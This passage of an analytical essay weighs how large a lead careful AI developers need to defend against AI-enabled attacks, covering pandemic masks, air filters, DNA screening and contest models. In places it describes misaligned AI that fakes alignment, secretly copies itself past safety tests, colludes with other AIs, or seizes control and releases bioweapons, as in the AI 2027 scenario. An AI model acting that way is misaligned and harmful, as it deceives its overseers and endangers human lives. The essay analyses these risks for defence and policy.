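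Even if the mission succeeded, its value would depend on how fast the pathogen spread. If cases doubled every ten days, they would grow about a thousandfold in the 100 days before a vaccine was ready, but if they doubled every three days, most people would have caught the disease by then unless something else had slowed the outbreak. For some pathogens, a vaccine may not be possible. Patel and colleagues note that many still have no effective vaccine despite decades of attempts.

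### Masks and clean air

Patel and colleagues therefore looked for physical defenses that work against unknown pathogens. A filter traps particles whichever pathogen they carry, so factories can make filters years before an attack.

For the fast scenario, they worked out how much protection a vital worker would need while sharing indoor air with infected people:

protection from the worker's mask × protection from the infected person's mask × air changes per hour ≥ 100,000

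Patel and colleagues chose reusable rubber half-masks. Good models let in about one particle in 200, and they assume that a version without an exhalation valve would let out equally few. If everyone wears one, the infected person's mask and the healthy worker's mask together reduce exposure by a factor of 40,000, and cleaning the air 2.5 times an hour provides the remaining protection needed. If only the healthy worker wears a mask, the room needs its air cleaned 500 times an hour, which isn't feasible.

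The result depends heavily on fit. US regulators assign this type of mask a protection factor of 10, meant to approximate the protection that the worst-protected 5% of wearers get. If a worker with that little protection shared a room with an infected colleague whose mask worked as planned, the room would need 50 air changes an hour. The plan can tolerate some bad fits because it aims to keep a little over half of the vital workers uninfected. It also assumes that nobody takes a mask off indoors at work, that the rest of the public avoids all in-person contact outside the household, and that vital workers never stay home out of fear. Patel and colleagues acknowledge that these assumptions are very optimistic.

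The equipment is fairly cheap. Sixteen million masks would cost $800 million if the government needed them within a year, or $400 million over three to five years, because the price of a rush order has to cover new factories. Ten million portable air filters would cost $1 billion on the fast schedule or $500 million on the slow one.

| Program | Masks | Air filters | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
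| Ready within one year | $800 million | $1 billion | $1.8 billion |
| Ready within three to five years | $400 million | $500 million | $900 million |

These prices exclude storage and replacement. The masks' filters last two to five years on the shelf, and the facepieces last five to ten. The masks would cover only about 5 percent of the US population, and buying one for all 340 million people at $25 each would cost $8.5 billion.

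Patel and colleagues knew of no evidence that the United States had enough masks or filters. Major manufacturers offered no models without an exhalation valve before 2020, and the Strategic National Stockpile, the federal reserve of medical supplies, began a pilot program to buy and distribute them in 2021. Even with enough equipment, distribution could be slow, because current rules require states to request supplies from the stockpile and then distribute them, which caused delays during COVID-19. Workers also need masks that fit, so Patel and colleagues recommend buying enough equipment to test the fit for 16 million people within a week.

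Germicidal ultraviolet light can inactivate pathogens in the air and could replace some of the filters, although Patel and colleagues priced only the filters. A building that runs either one all the time can slow an outbreak before anyone notices it, which is an advantage over masks. Both do less against infection at close range. Patel and colleagues consider clean air and masks too unreliable by themselves in the worst cases, when people keep meeting normally because they don't know anything is wrong.

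Nobody has tested the whole system. The study suggests trying it at some isolated military bases and comparing ordinary respiratory infections there with those at unprotected bases. If the infections spread anyway, the plan needs rethinking, and even if they don't, it might still fail against a much more contagious pathogen.

### Early detection

Patel and colleagues also imagine a silent outbreak, in which people infect others for months before anyone has recognizable symptoms. With no one taking precautions, cases double every 1.6 days and half the population has caught the disease by day 44. Patel and colleagues are not sure that a silent outbreak this fast is biologically possible, but they know of no reason to rule it out.

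Ordinary tests look for known pathogens. The study proposes reading all the genetic material in a sample and looking for unfamiliar sequences that keep appearing. Every day, laboratories would analyze wastewater from aircraft at ten major international airports and nasal swabs from 10,000 volunteers. The goal is to detect a new pathogen before it has infected 1 percent of the population.

That would leave little time. Going from 1 percent to 50 percent takes 5.6 doublings, or nine days at the same pace. If the authorities impose controls immediately and lengthen the doubling time to 3.43 days, the same growth takes 19 days. No factory could make 16 million masks in that time, so detection is useful mainly to a country that already has them. The warning may also be hard to act on. Officials can't tell from an unfamiliar sequence how dangerous the disease is, and they would have to shut down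 much of the economy over an illness that nobody can see.

### Screening DNA orders

Companies that make DNA to order could stop some attacks before they begin by screening requests for dangerous sequences and verifying who their customers are. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare et al., 2026) lists both measures among the ways to reduce the risk of AI-enabled attacks. Screening works before there is a pathogen to multiply, so refusing an order can prevent more harm than any later response. But nearly every supplier has to screen, since a customer refused by one company can try another. Screening also doesn't help after a release, when masks and clean air still would.

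Leicht and Phillips-Robins want governments to set up screening, pathogen surveillance and stockpiles of protective equipment ahead of time. They warn that approving AI models before release would not be enough by itself. They also warn that a developer that discovers dangerous biological abilities in its next model may hesitate to report them if it expects the government to respond with a ban. Defenders would then lose part of their head start.

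### Months matter more than the ratio

For software, a ratio of effort and a lead in months were roughly two measures of the same thing, but for pathogens a developer can have a large advantage on one and a small advantage on the other. Suppose one careful developer has 500 times as much computing power as the attackers, but they get an equally capable model on the same day. Another has only eight times the attackers' effort, but they take a year to get a comparable model. On the day of an attack, the first developer can design hundreds of vaccines but must then wait for the trials. The second developer's lead gives a government a year to stockpile masks.

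At a four-month doubling time, a one-year program requires an eightfold lead, a three-year program a 512-fold lead, and a five-year program a lead of about 33,000-fold. In 2026, defenders were four to seven months ahead of open models, at least on cyber tasks, which is too short for even the one-year rush program.

Defenders can start buying masks and installing air filters years before a dangerous model exists, because this work takes money and factories but no advanced AI. This is the clearest form of Toner's adaptation buffer. In the fast scenario, a country with all this equipment in place might need no AI lead, while one that has ordered nothing needs a lead of at least a year.

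The ratio would matter more if AI greatly shortened the slow steps. Bengio and colleagues think using AI to detect pathogens and develop vaccines and drugs is likely to be a key part of the response. *You don't understand the offense-defense balance* quotes Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, who sees an asymmetry between attack and defense in biology but finds it conceivable that technology could shift the balance toward defense. A drug that worked against many viruses would be a big step in that direction, because a government could stockpile it like masks. But somebody would still have to develop, test and manufacture it before the attack.

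### Does biology favor the attacker?

According to Bengio and colleagues, one study suggests that offense currently has the advantage in biology and that AI may increase it. The study is *Exploring the Offense-Defense Balance of Biology* (2025), by Casey Aveggio and colleagues at RAND. Turner (2025), in *Asymmetries in Biosecurity*, summarizes the five differences it found between attackers and defenders:

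- Speed: a pathogen spreads exponentially, while a vaccine has to go through discovery, testing, approval, manufacture and distribution.
- Cost: an attack might cost hundreds of thousands of dollars, while defenses cost billions, and much of that cost recurs every year.
- Range of threats: an attacker can choose one of more than 1,500 known human pathogens, or a new variant, as well as the time and place.
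- Tolerance for failure: an attacker can fail and try again, while a single failure of the defense could be a catastrophe.
- Access to tools and knowledge: defenders have more money, better laboratories and open science, while attackers have to hide.

Only access favors defenders, and Aveggio and colleagues expect that advantage to shrink as biotechnology gets cheaper. The study describes these differences in general terms, and a count of four to one doesn't show how far the balance tilts.

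The range of threats matters a great deal for vaccines but very little for air filters. Defense may be affordable even though it costs far more than the attack. If an attack costs $300,000 and a one-year program of masks and filters costs $1.8 billion, the defender spends 6,000 times as much as the attacker. On Lynn-Jones's measure that is extreme offense dominance, and it would ruin the defender if the two sides were equally rich countries. But the US government spends about $7 trillion a year, and the program would take less than 0.03 percent of that.

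Speed is a harder problem, because spending more money after a release can't recover lost time. Hendrycks and colleagues also expect cures to lag behind new threats, and point out that many viruses still have no cure. They cite the Strategic Defense Initiative, a US program to intercept nuclear missiles, as a warning about trying to shift the offense-defense balance for weapons of mass destruction. The program was very expensive and never produced a reliable defense. That comparison seems too pessimistic for masks and filters, which don't have to identify or chase what they stop. It fits vaccines better, because an attacker may be able to choose a pathogen that existing vaccines don't cover.

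Attackers therefore have the advantage in biology when defenders wait for an attack before responding, but they may not when defenders prepare. Patel and colleagues conclude that physical defenses against their scenarios are plausible, and that single governments, possibly even philanthropists, could afford them.

### How much AI helps an attacker

AI models do very well on written tests of biological knowledge. In one 2025 study that Bengio and colleagues describe, OpenAI's o3 model outperformed 94 percent of experts at troubleshooting virology laboratory procedures. Models have improved a lot since then.

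Studies of people using AI have given mixed results. Bengio and colleagues report that most early studies, often with few participants, found little or no effect. A later study found that models without safeguards helped people substantially more than the internet alone did on tasks that stood in for acquiring a biological weapon. Hong and colleagues then ran a randomized trial with 153 novices in a real laboratory, published in February 2026 as *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*. AI assistance made no significant difference to whether the novices completed a core set of biology tasks.

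The trial is good evidence that the models of mid-2025 did not turn most beginners into competent laboratory workers. It is weaker evidence about the present, because those models are more than a year old. A trial of that size can also miss a moderate effect. The participants were novices, and AI might help trained biologists more, though Bengio and colleagues report that experts still disagree about this.

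A large gain in knowledge may also produce only a small gain in results because some steps of an attack don't depend on knowledge. Suppose an attacker has to complete five independent steps, each with a 50 percent chance of success. The chance of completing all five is about 3 percent. If AI raises the chance to 90 percent for the two steps that depend on knowledge and the other three stay as hard as before, the total rises to only about 10 percent, though that is still more than three times the original risk.

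AI companies have become more cautious as their models have improved. In 2025, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind each released models with extra safeguards because their tests could not rule out that the models would significantly help novices. By September 2026, Anthropic was treating Claude Opus 5.5 as having reached the lower of its thresholds for chemical and biological risk, the one for weapons that already exist. In November, it judged that Claude Mythos 5.2 had not crossed the higher threshold, for novel weapons. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz agreed but doubted that such tests would warn of a sudden jump in ability.

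Besides general-purpose models, researchers have built many specialized AI tools for biology. Bengio and colleagues cite a survey of 375 of these tools, in which only 3 percent had any safeguards.

### What still stands in an attacker's way

An attacker needs equipment, regulated materials and the skill to carry out complicated procedures without attracting attention. AI can suggest a design, but Bengio and colleagues note that designs from biological AI tools often don't work and need laboratory testing. Aum Shinrikyo, the Japanese cult that killed 13 people with a chemical weapon in the Tokyo subway in 1995, had earlier tried and failed to use biological weapons.

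In *Contemporary Foundation AI Models Increase Biological Weapons Risk*, Brent and McKelvey (2025) argue that safety assessments rely too heavily on one of these obstacles, the hands-on skill that people supposedly can't learn from written instructions. They cite a Norwegian extremist who carried out complex chemical work to build a bomb. His case shows that a determined amateur can sometimes succeed, though chemical work may not be a good guide to work with living organisms. The trial by Hong and colleagues suggests that practical work was still hard for most beginners in 2025, but an attack needs only one unusually capable or persistent person.

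Motive may be a larger obstacle than skill. In *Are We Ready for a ‘DeepSeek for Bioweapons’?*, Adler (2025), who used to lead dangerous-capability testing at OpenAI, accepts that few people want to harm others with biological weapons and that laboratory materials could prove harder to get than expected. He doesn't find this very comforting. Anthropic had just released Claude Opus 4, the first model for which it could not rule out significant help with such weapons. Adler expected other developers to match it within months, and one of them might publish the weights.

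If open models trail the frontier by as much in biology as in cybersecurity, models at the level of Claude Opus 4 have probably been freely available since late 2025. No catastrophic attack has happened since then, which is mildly reassuring about the obstacles to one. But a year is a short time to judge the risk of such a rare event, and funding for vaccines and treatments fell over the same period.

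### Is the required lead unbounded or only long?

The answer depends on whether defenders can make an outbreak shrink. Suppose each infected person would infect R others if nobody took precautions. Cases fall if defenses block more than this share of transmissions:

share to block = 1 − 1/R

If each infected person would otherwise infect three others (an R of 3), defenders have to block two thirds of transmissions. For measles, the most contagious disease known, common estimates of R are 12 to 18, which means blocking 92 to 94 percent. An R of 30 would require 97 percent. The share approaches 100 percent but never reaches it, so some level of defense can stop even an extremely contagious pathogen. Above that level, delays no longer multiply cases, and defenders have time to develop a vaccine. This is a kind of saturation, and the lead needed to reach it is the time it takes to build and distribute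 the defensive equipment, probably one to five years.

People's behavior could keep defenders below that level. If one transmission in ten happens where people take no precautions, such as between family members at home, defenses can block at most 90 percent of transmission, and any pathogen with an R above 10 keeps spreading. Better AI does little to lower this remaining risk. For the silent scenario, Patel and colleagues suggest that vital workers might have to wear masks at home and sleep in separate rooms. People might do that for a few weeks, but keeping it up for 130 days would be harder.

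The hardest case is a pathogen that can multiply and persist in the environment, which Patel and colleagues call the saturating scenario. It wouldn't need infected people to keep it going, so keeping people apart would not make it die out. Protection would depend on full-body suits and on shelters that keep out unfiltered air. Patel and colleagues recommend specific types and amounts of equipment for the other two scenarios, but for this one they recommend building prototypes and answering basic questions about how well the suits and shelters work. Until somebody does that work, nobody can estimate even roughly how large a lead defenders would need.

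## How much of a lead reaches the defense

The earlier calculations of the required lead assume that the careful side can put all of its AI's effort into defense as soon as it has the model. In practice, paying customers use much of that effort, the law forbids some uses of it, and many organizations are slow to install anything new. So a careful developer can be far ahead in the laboratory while the hospitals and power companies it wants to protect are hardly safer than before.

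Suppose that only a share u of the careful side's effort reaches the defense. Then:

lead needed in the laboratory = required lead / u

extra months of lead = doubling time × log2(1/u)

If a quarter of the careful side's lead reaches the defense (u = 1/4), that side needs four times the lead, or two more doublings of effort. A required lead of eightfold becomes 32-fold. If effort doubles every four months, the required lead grows from 12 months to 20.

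| Share that reaches the defense | Extra doublings | Extra lead at a four-month doubling time | Extra lead at a seven-month doubling time |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1/2 | 1 | 4 months | 7 months |
| 1/4 | 2 | 8 months | 14 months |
| 1/10 | 3.3 | 13 months | 23 months |
| 1/100 | 6.6 | 27 months | 47 months |

A seven-month lead, about the most that defenders had over open models in 2026, gives them 3.4 times the attackers' effort. If the careful side used only a quarter of its effort for defense, it would have about 0.84 times the attackers' effort and would effectively be behind. The ratio would return to 3.4 if the attackers also spent three quarters of their effort on other things. Some criminals probably do, but someone set on causing a catastrophe might not.

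### More computing and better models

Boaz Barak, a computer scientist at Harvard, argues in *Six Thoughts On AI Safety* (2025) that humanity can survive a misaligned superintelligence, an AI that is far more capable than people and has goals that conflict with theirs. He thinks the damage such a system can do depends on its power relative to everyone else's. For example, North Korea, with its estimated 50 or more nuclear bombs, might have ruled the world 200 years ago, but today it is a poor and isolated country.

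Barak treats computing power as a rough measure of intelligence and divides its uses into attack, defense and ordinary business. Order holds today because societies spend much more on defense and policing than criminals and rogue states spend on attacks. If AI multiplies the effectiveness of both sides, that balance could continue, although the ratio needed for safety might change.

How much of a lead reaches the defense depends largely on how much computing goes to ordinary business. Suppose careful developers run 90 percent of the world's AI chips and attackers run 1 percent. If the careful developers use 5 percent of their chips for defense and the attackers use all of theirs to attack, the careful developers' 90-to-1 lead in chips shrinks to 4.5 to 1 in chips used for defense versus attack. Barak wants developers always to spend a fixed and sufficiently high share of their computing on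 safety research, monitoring and mitigation, which would amount to setting a minimum for u.

Nobody knows what ratio would be enough. In the comments on *Six Thoughts On AI Safety*, Barak guessed that 5,000 biology experts preparing defenses would have a good chance against 50 trying to cause as much damage as possible. One critic thought the attackers' advantage could be well over a hundredfold for mirror bacteria, hypothetical organisms built from mirror-image molecules that immune systems might not recognize. Barak replied that they were not a biology expert and weren't sure intelligence was the bottleneck for either side. If the required ratio were 100 and only a quarter of the careful side's effort reached the defense, the careful side would need a 400-fold lead, or about 35 months.

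They also disagreed about the largest attacks. Barak expects killing 99 percent of people to be perhaps ten times as hard as killing 90 percent, so the last steps toward extinction would be very hard for an attacker. The critic thought it would be about twice as hard, and added that defeating an AI after it had killed 90 percent of humanity would not comfort most people.

Another commenter doubted that the careful side would be ahead at all, because companies that take care to align their AI go somewhat slower and lose some performance. The most powerful systems at any given time may therefore be misaligned. Barak answered that customers want AI that reliably follows instructions, which gives companies a commercial reason to invest in alignment. But a system that only pretends to be aligned could look just as useful until it acts, so some of a leading developer's AI may not count as effort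 on the careful side.

### Copying the other side's strategy

In games such as tic-tac-toe, where an extra move can never hurt, a strategy-stealing argument shows that the second player can't have a winning strategy. If the second player had one, the first player could make any opening move and then follow the same strategy, and both players would win, which is impossible.

In *The strategy-stealing assumption* (2019), Paul Christiano applied a similar idea to AI. Suppose people with aligned AI control 99 percent of the world's resources and a misaligned AI controls 1 percent. Whatever plan the misaligned AI uses to gain influence, people could follow a similar plan with their own resources, so they should end up with about 99 percent of the influence over the long-run future. Christiano treats this as an assumption and discusses how it can fail.

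Even if the assumption holds, it doesn't guarantee containment, because a misaligned AI that ends up with 1 percent of the influence may still have released a pathogen along the way.

Copying the hostile AI's plan also fails against a surprise attack. If the AI's best plan is a single overwhelming strike, the careful side can copy it only by destroying the AI first, which requires knowing that the AI exists.

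The two sides may also differ in how much they fear mutual destruction. A reply to Christiano's argument illustrates this with a small game. The careful side values winning at 3, losing at 2 and mutual destruction at 0. Its opponent values winning at 3 and everything else at 0. The careful side moves first, and each side can attack, pass or surrender. An attack wins 60 percent of the time and otherwise destroys both sides. If both pass, each wins half the time.

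On its turn, the opponent would attack, because 0.6 × 3 = 1.8 is better than 0.5 × 3 = 1.5. The careful side can therefore expect 1.2 from passing (0.6 × 2) and 1.8 from attacking first. Surrendering gives it 2, so it surrenders, even though it had the same moves as its opponent and went first. In this game, the careful side needs a lead before it will resist. If better AI raised its chance of a successful attack above two thirds, attacking would be worth more than surrendering.

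Careful developers usually want their AI to defer to people, which may also make it less competitive. One critic of Christiano argued that such an AI would go along with its users' mistakes and could not use a strategy too subtle for them to understand. Christiano replied that users can ask for something general, such as influence they can use however they later choose, and let a smarter AI judge which resources would provide it. That may work, but only for users who trust the smarter AI. In a talk, Joe Carlsmith raised the more basic worry that people who care about beauty or preventing suffering may lose out in the long run to systems that pursue growth and power for their own sake.

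### What the law allows

The careful side can't copy strategies that break the law. In *AI offense-defense balance in a multipolar world*, Otto Barten and Sammy Martin note that a hostile AI can spread to every server it manages to hack and hire people with stolen money. The owners of a defensive AI are liable for what it does. Barten and Martin consider five legal forms that such an AI could take:

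- A security company can protect its clients' systems but may have few rights on anyone else's.
- A police force has wider powers, but only on its own territory and only after someone has broken a law.
- An army can act abroad, though usually not against its own citizens, and it risks starting a war.
- A security service can act in secret at home or abroad, but discovery could escalate a conflict.
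- A sovereign, meaning an AI that has taken over the functions of a state, can do whatever the constitution permits.

A private developer's AI would normally fall into the first group. It could repair a client's servers but couldn't delete a published model from a stranger's laptop. If a system has escaped its owner's control, the owner may well agree to let others stop it. But some owners may want their AI to take over, or may not believe it is dangerous. Defenders might then need police powers, and might have to wait for the AI to do something illegal.

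Barten and Martin acknowledge that operating legally has advantages, including money, staff, public credibility and help from the authorities. Governments could also give defensive AI more freedom, though such rules could be dangerous and hard to pass. How much the law reduces a lead depends on the method of containment. Installing air filters or repairing one's own software is already legal, so the law does little to reduce a lead used that way. It reduces the lead much more when containment means finding and shutting down every copy of a dangerous system.

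### Dangerous abilities and permission to use them

*An AI defense-offense symmetry thesis* proposes that a defensive AI needs broadly all the abilities of the AI it defends against, though perhaps at a higher or lower level. For example, hackers and security professionals both have to understand programs and networks and search for flaws, and some hackers later become good defenders. If the thesis is right, a weak AI can't protect the world from a strong one, so careful developers have to build dangerous systems before reckless developers do.

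The essay also says the thesis might fail because defenders can sometimes rule out flaws without finding them one by one. Formal verification does this, and it requires very different skills from hacking. Masks and air filters block even pathogens that nobody on the careful side could design. So the thesis seems roughly right for finding flaws in existing code, but wrong wherever defenders can build a general barrier.

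Where this is true, someone has to trust careful developers with dangerous models. Byrnes doubted that people would, and expected responsible developers to be reluctant to use powerful AI aggressively. Besides preventing anyone from building AGI, Byrnes considered two other options: using friendly AGIs that do not accept human correction, or building a massive defense after an AI-related catastrophe. Neither seemed likely to Byrnes, partly because an imperfect attempt could itself be disastrous.

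In June 2026, the US government showed how quickly it can withdraw permission to use or release an AI model. Leicht and Phillips-Robins write that a White House executive order early that month started a voluntary process for developers to share models with the government before release. Less than two weeks later, the administration banned access to Mythos worldwide and stopped OpenAI from releasing its latest model to the public. On June 26, the government let some US companies have Mythos (Albergotti and Smith (2026), *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies*). Four days later, after a Commerce Department review, it lifted the export limits on Claude Mythos 5 and the related Claude Fable 5 (Miller (2026), *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*).

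The restrictions lasted two to three weeks. If they had stopped all defensive work for three weeks, the 143-day head start over GLM-5.3 would have shrunk to 122 days. The defenders in the earlier example, who needed 110 days, would still have finished with 12 days to spare instead of 33. The actual loss was probably smaller, because defenders could keep using older models and apply fixes they already had. A ban of several months would have been much more serious.

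The reason for the ban is more worrying than its length. According to Leicht and Phillips-Robins, the government imposed it because of a vulnerability that Anthropic claimed was common in openly available models. If Anthropic was right, the ban took the best model away from defenders and left attackers with models that had the same vulnerability. The administration also reportedly delayed giving Mythos to more companies, partly because of a shortage of computing power. Nextgov, which published Kelley and DiMolfetta's *US to lift export controls on key Anthropic models* (2026), also reported that even parts of the National Security Agency had lost access to Mythos 5 in a supply chain dispute involving Anthropic.

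### When everyone has better AI

A more hopeful view is that defenders don't need to be ahead if their technology improves along with the attackers'. In April 2025, Daniel Kokotajlo, Scott Alexander and others published *AI 2027*, a detailed scenario of how superhuman AI might arrive. In its worse ending, an AI called Consensus-1 gains control of the world and kills almost everyone with biological weapons in 2030.

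In *My response to AI 2027*, Vitalik Buterin (2025) objects that the leading AI in the AI 2027 scenario gains enormous powers while everyone else's defenses stay roughly as they are, even though the scenario includes cures for cancer and aging by 2029. He argues that if the strongest AI can cover fields and forests with factories and solar farms, the second strongest can equip buildings with sensors, germicidal lamps and air filters.

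Buterin, the co-founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, estimates that better air could cut the spread of airborne diseases fourfold, telling people immediately that they are infected could cut it another threefold, and strengthening the immune system another 1.5-fold. Combined, these measures would cut spread 18-fold (4 × 3 × 1.5). Buterin gives a range of 10- to 20-fold and thinks this would stop even measles, but it might barely do so. At the high estimate of 18 infections per measles patient, an 18-fold reduction only keeps the outbreak from growing, and a tenfold reduction is not enough. The estimate also assumes that the three measures work independently and that nearly everyone uses them.

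Buterin doesn't expect humans to win cleanly. An AI that already holds a strong position might not attack if it thought the attack could partly fail, so even an imperfect defense could deter it. But deterrence depends on local authorities that the leading AI doesn't control, defenses it can't hack all at once, and a public it hasn't persuaded to stop defending itself.

One critic answered that surviving a first strike is much easier than winning a war. In the scenario, Consensus-1 has the industry of both the United States and China. Even if France had unhackable power stations, it would still have to defeat a vast army of robots and drones. Several companies' AIs could also all be misaligned and work together against people. Another reader thought one of those AIs might expose the others, and that people could use courts and contracts to offer it a credible deal. The critic doubted people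 would offer enough, or would know which AI was telling the truth.

Barten and Martin are less optimistic than Buterin about several of the same domains, although they call their own assessment speculative.

| Domain | Barten and Martin's view of the current balance | What Buterin expects better technology to do |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Biology | Strongly favors offense | Make a sudden, complete victory for the attacker unlikely |
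| Cybersecurity | Moderately favors offense | Strongly favor defense in the end, as developers find flaws before release |
| Persuasion | Unclear, possibly favors offense at scale | Give people a personal AI that checks what they see and hear |

Barten and Martin describe the present balance, while Buterin describes what much better technology could achieve, so their views conflict less than they seem to. They disagree most about how defenses combine. Buterin hopes that many partial defenses will add up. Barten and Martin agree that layers help when an attack takes several steps. In their hypothetical example, a misaligned logistics AI passes its safety tests and secretly copies itself to other systems, but network monitors detect the unusual traffic and people isolate its servers in time.

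But they also state a "single domain theorem": the whole defense fails if attackers can win in one domain and that is enough for a takeover. This is true almost by definition, and the hard question is whether such a domain exists. If biology is one, for example, a 20-month lead in cybersecurity would not make up for the careful side being a year short of the lead it needs in biology. One of Barak's critics made a similar point about new technologies. If ten of them appeared within a few years and defenders had an independent 95 percent chance of handling each, they would handle all ten only about 60 percent of the time.

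Buterin also doubts that a long lead is safe, because if one developer gets very far ahead and its system turns out to be misaligned, nobody can defend against it. On this view, the lead that lets a careful developer contain a reckless one could also leave everyone dependent on the careful developer's judgment. Buterin therefore wants defensive technology to spread widely. But open models that help small defenders also help attackers, as GLM-5.3 did. Buterin also doesn't think open-source release by itself justifies faster progress at the frontier.

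### Organizations that use none of the lead

Even freely available defenses protect only the organizations that install them. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology* distinguishes between inventing better AI, developing it into products, and spreading those products through society. It argues that AI spreads slowly in safety-critical areas. New technology can also require changes to the law and to how organizations work.

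In *Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders*, Benjamin Murphy and Twm Stone examine what they call trailing-edge organizations, which rely on old software, have few security staff and are slow to install updates. They cite a UK government survey in which only 32 percent of businesses had a policy of installing security updates within two weeks. Only 40 percent had two-factor authentication, which requires proof of identity beyond a password, and 19 percent had given staff any cybersecurity training in the past year.

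Two attacks in 2017 show how little a lead in finding flaws helps such organizations. WannaCry encrypted files on hundreds of thousands of computers and did more than $4 billion in damage. About two months earlier, Microsoft had released a fix for the flaw it used. In the other attack, hackers stole the records of about 148 million Americans from the credit agency Equifax through a flaw whose fix was already public. Equifax had updated most of its systems within days but missed one old web application. The attack began two months later, and the company took another 76 days to notice. An earlier audit had recommended automatic updates and a complete inventory of the company's systems, but Equifax had done neither.

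An average can hide this problem. Suppose 32 percent of organizations use all of the careful side's lead and the rest use none. With an average share of 0.32, the correction suggests that about seven more months of lead would make up for the loss. But attackers can choose to target the other 68 percent, and because u is zero for those organizations, no lead is long enough to protect them.

Many of these organizations have escaped serious attacks because skilled attackers were scarce and had better targets. Murphy and Stone expect AI to make attacks easy enough that being an unattractive target no longer offers much protection. They acknowledge that customers of large technology companies benefit from those companies' security. A small business whose devices update automatically gets part of the lead without doing anything. Automatic updates don't help with software the business wrote itself,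 or with open-source code whose maintainers are still working through a backlog like the one Project Glasswing left.

### Making up for the loss

When the share is low but above zero, the careful side can compensate with more computing. It has enough if

advantage from better models × advantage in computing × share used ≥ required lead

Suppose the careful side needs an eightfold lead and can put a quarter of its effort into defense. Having models 12 months ahead gives it an eightfold advantage at a four-month doubling time. If it also has four times as much computing power as the attackers, its lead in defense is 8 × 4 × 1/4 = 8, which is just enough. Chip controls can help by keeping the attackers' share of computing power small.

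Raising the share of the lead that reaches the defense from a quarter to a half helps as much as one doubling, or four months of progress in the laboratory. An automatic update system, for example, might let a hospital that is slow to install updates use most of the existing lead.

Early preparation compensates for delays. Suppose careful developers are 12 months ahead, and defenders need nine months to get legal permission, sign contracts and train staff, then six months to repair their systems. That takes 15 months, three more than the lead. If defenders do the first nine months of work before the careful developers' model exists, they can finish the repairs with six months to spare.

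Some of this preparation is up to governments. Leicht and Phillips-Robins want the US government to hire more technical experts and set its tests and standards in advance, so that officials have options besides a sudden ban and doing nothing. An agreed procedure might have prevented the June restrictions, or at least let defenders keep their access while officials investigated.

Companies have less reason to prepare. Murphy and Stone note that companies rarely pay for the harm a breach does to their customers, and that many raise security spending sharply only after an attack.

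## Whether any lead is enough when one successful attack is catastrophic

A company that tightens its security after a breach has at least survived the breach. If a single successful attack could kill a large share of humanity, defenders may never get to learn from it. That leads to an argument that no lead in AI can be enough:

- People or AI systems will keep trying to cause a catastrophe.
- Each attempt has some chance of success, however good the defense is.
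- One success is enough, and nobody can undo it.

If the attempts are independent and each succeeds with probability p, the chance that at least one of n attempts succeeds is

1 − (1 − p)^n

For any fixed p above zero, this chance approaches 1 as n grows. To keep the total risk over 1,000 attempts to 1 percent, p has to be about 1 in 100,000. Nobody knows how many attempts to expect, so these numbers and most of those below are only illustrations.

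A larger lead lowers p, the chance that any one attempt succeeds. Whether some lead is enough depends on how quickly p falls as the lead grows, and on whether attempts recur, succeed or fail independently of one another, and cause irreversible harm when they succeed.

### A world that one group could ruin

This argument would be hardest to answer in the kind of world the philosopher Nick Bostrom describes in *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019). He compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. Most of the balls drawn so far have been white (beneficial) or gray (mixed). A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilization that invents it, and the hypothesis is that the urn contains at least one.

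His main example is "easy nukes". When the physicist Leo Szilard thought of the nuclear chain reaction in 1933, nobody knew how hard it would be to build a bomb. A bomb turned out to need several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which are very difficult to produce. Suppose instead that anyone could set off a nuclear explosion with a piece of glass, some metal and a battery. Governments could not keep the secret for long or confiscate all the glass and batteries, and a few people would destroy cities for revenge, for extortion or just to see what would happen.

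Bostrom uses the term "apocalyptic residual" for people who would carry out a catastrophic attack even at great cost to themselves. He finds it plausible that they number more than one in a million, which is more than 8,000 people in a world of eight billion. Almost none of them has the means to carry out such an attack today.

In Bostrom's "easy nukes" scenario, civilization would be devastated only if hundreds of people each destroyed a city. In his "moderately easy bio-doom" scenario, a semi-skilled team of five has to work for a year, but a single release of what they make is enough to kill billions. Because only one group has to succeed, Bostrom thinks civilization would probably last no more than a few years. If the same team spent the year making one crude nuclear bomb instead, most cities would probably survive.

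Bostrom leaves open whether the urn of possible inventions contains a black ball, though he thinks it would be unreasonable to be confident that it doesn't. A black ball is a technology that by default destroys the civilization that invents it. The prediction of ruin assumes that the world stays roughly as it is, with states that can't reliably stop individuals and no reliable way to make states cooperate. The bio-doom scenario assumes that a team that does the work will usually succeed. It shows what happens if attacks are likely to succeed, but it doesn't rule out that better defenses could lower those odds.

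Bostrom allows for that, since a vulnerability closes once protection becomes affordable. But he also considers technologies that would still favor destruction after people have developed nearly everything possible. The risk floor for such a technology would stay above any reasonable limit, and no lead would help.

### How fast the risk falls as the lead grows

The economist Jack Hirshleifer compared two families of contest success functions that give very different answers. In the ratio form, which economists had long used, the attacker's chance of success depends on the ratio of the two sides' efforts:

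p = A^m / (A^m + D^m)

The exponent m determines how much an advantage in effort changes p, the attacker's chance of success. At equal effort, p is one half for any m. If m = 1, an attacker with a ninth of the defender's effort succeeds one time in ten, and the defender needs 100,000 times the attacker's effort to bring p down to 1 in 100,000. If m = 3, the defender needs only 46 times the attacker's effort to bring p down that far.

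Hirshleifer (1989), in *Conflict and rent-seeking success functions*, proposed a difference form as an alternative:

p = 1 / (1 + e^(k(D − A)))

Here the attacker's chance of success, p, depends on the difference in effort between the two sides, and k sets how much each unit of difference affects that chance. The defender needs a gap of ln(1/p − 1) / k, which grows only with the logarithm of 1/p. With k = 0.04, a value from Hirshleifer's examples, reducing p to 1 in 100,000 requires a gap of 288 units, and each further tenfold reduction adds about 58. Against an attacker who makes 100 units of effort, the defender needs 388, a lead of 3.9 to 1.

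| Chance of success per attempt | Required lead, ratio form with m = 1 | Required lead, ratio form with m = 3 | Required lead, difference form |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 in 1,000 | 1,000 (40 months) | 10 (13 months) | 2.7 (6 months) |
| 1 in 100,000 | 100,000 (66 months) | 46 (22 months) | 3.9 (8 months) |
| 1 in 10 million | 10 million (93 months) | 215 (31 months) | 5.0 (9 months) |

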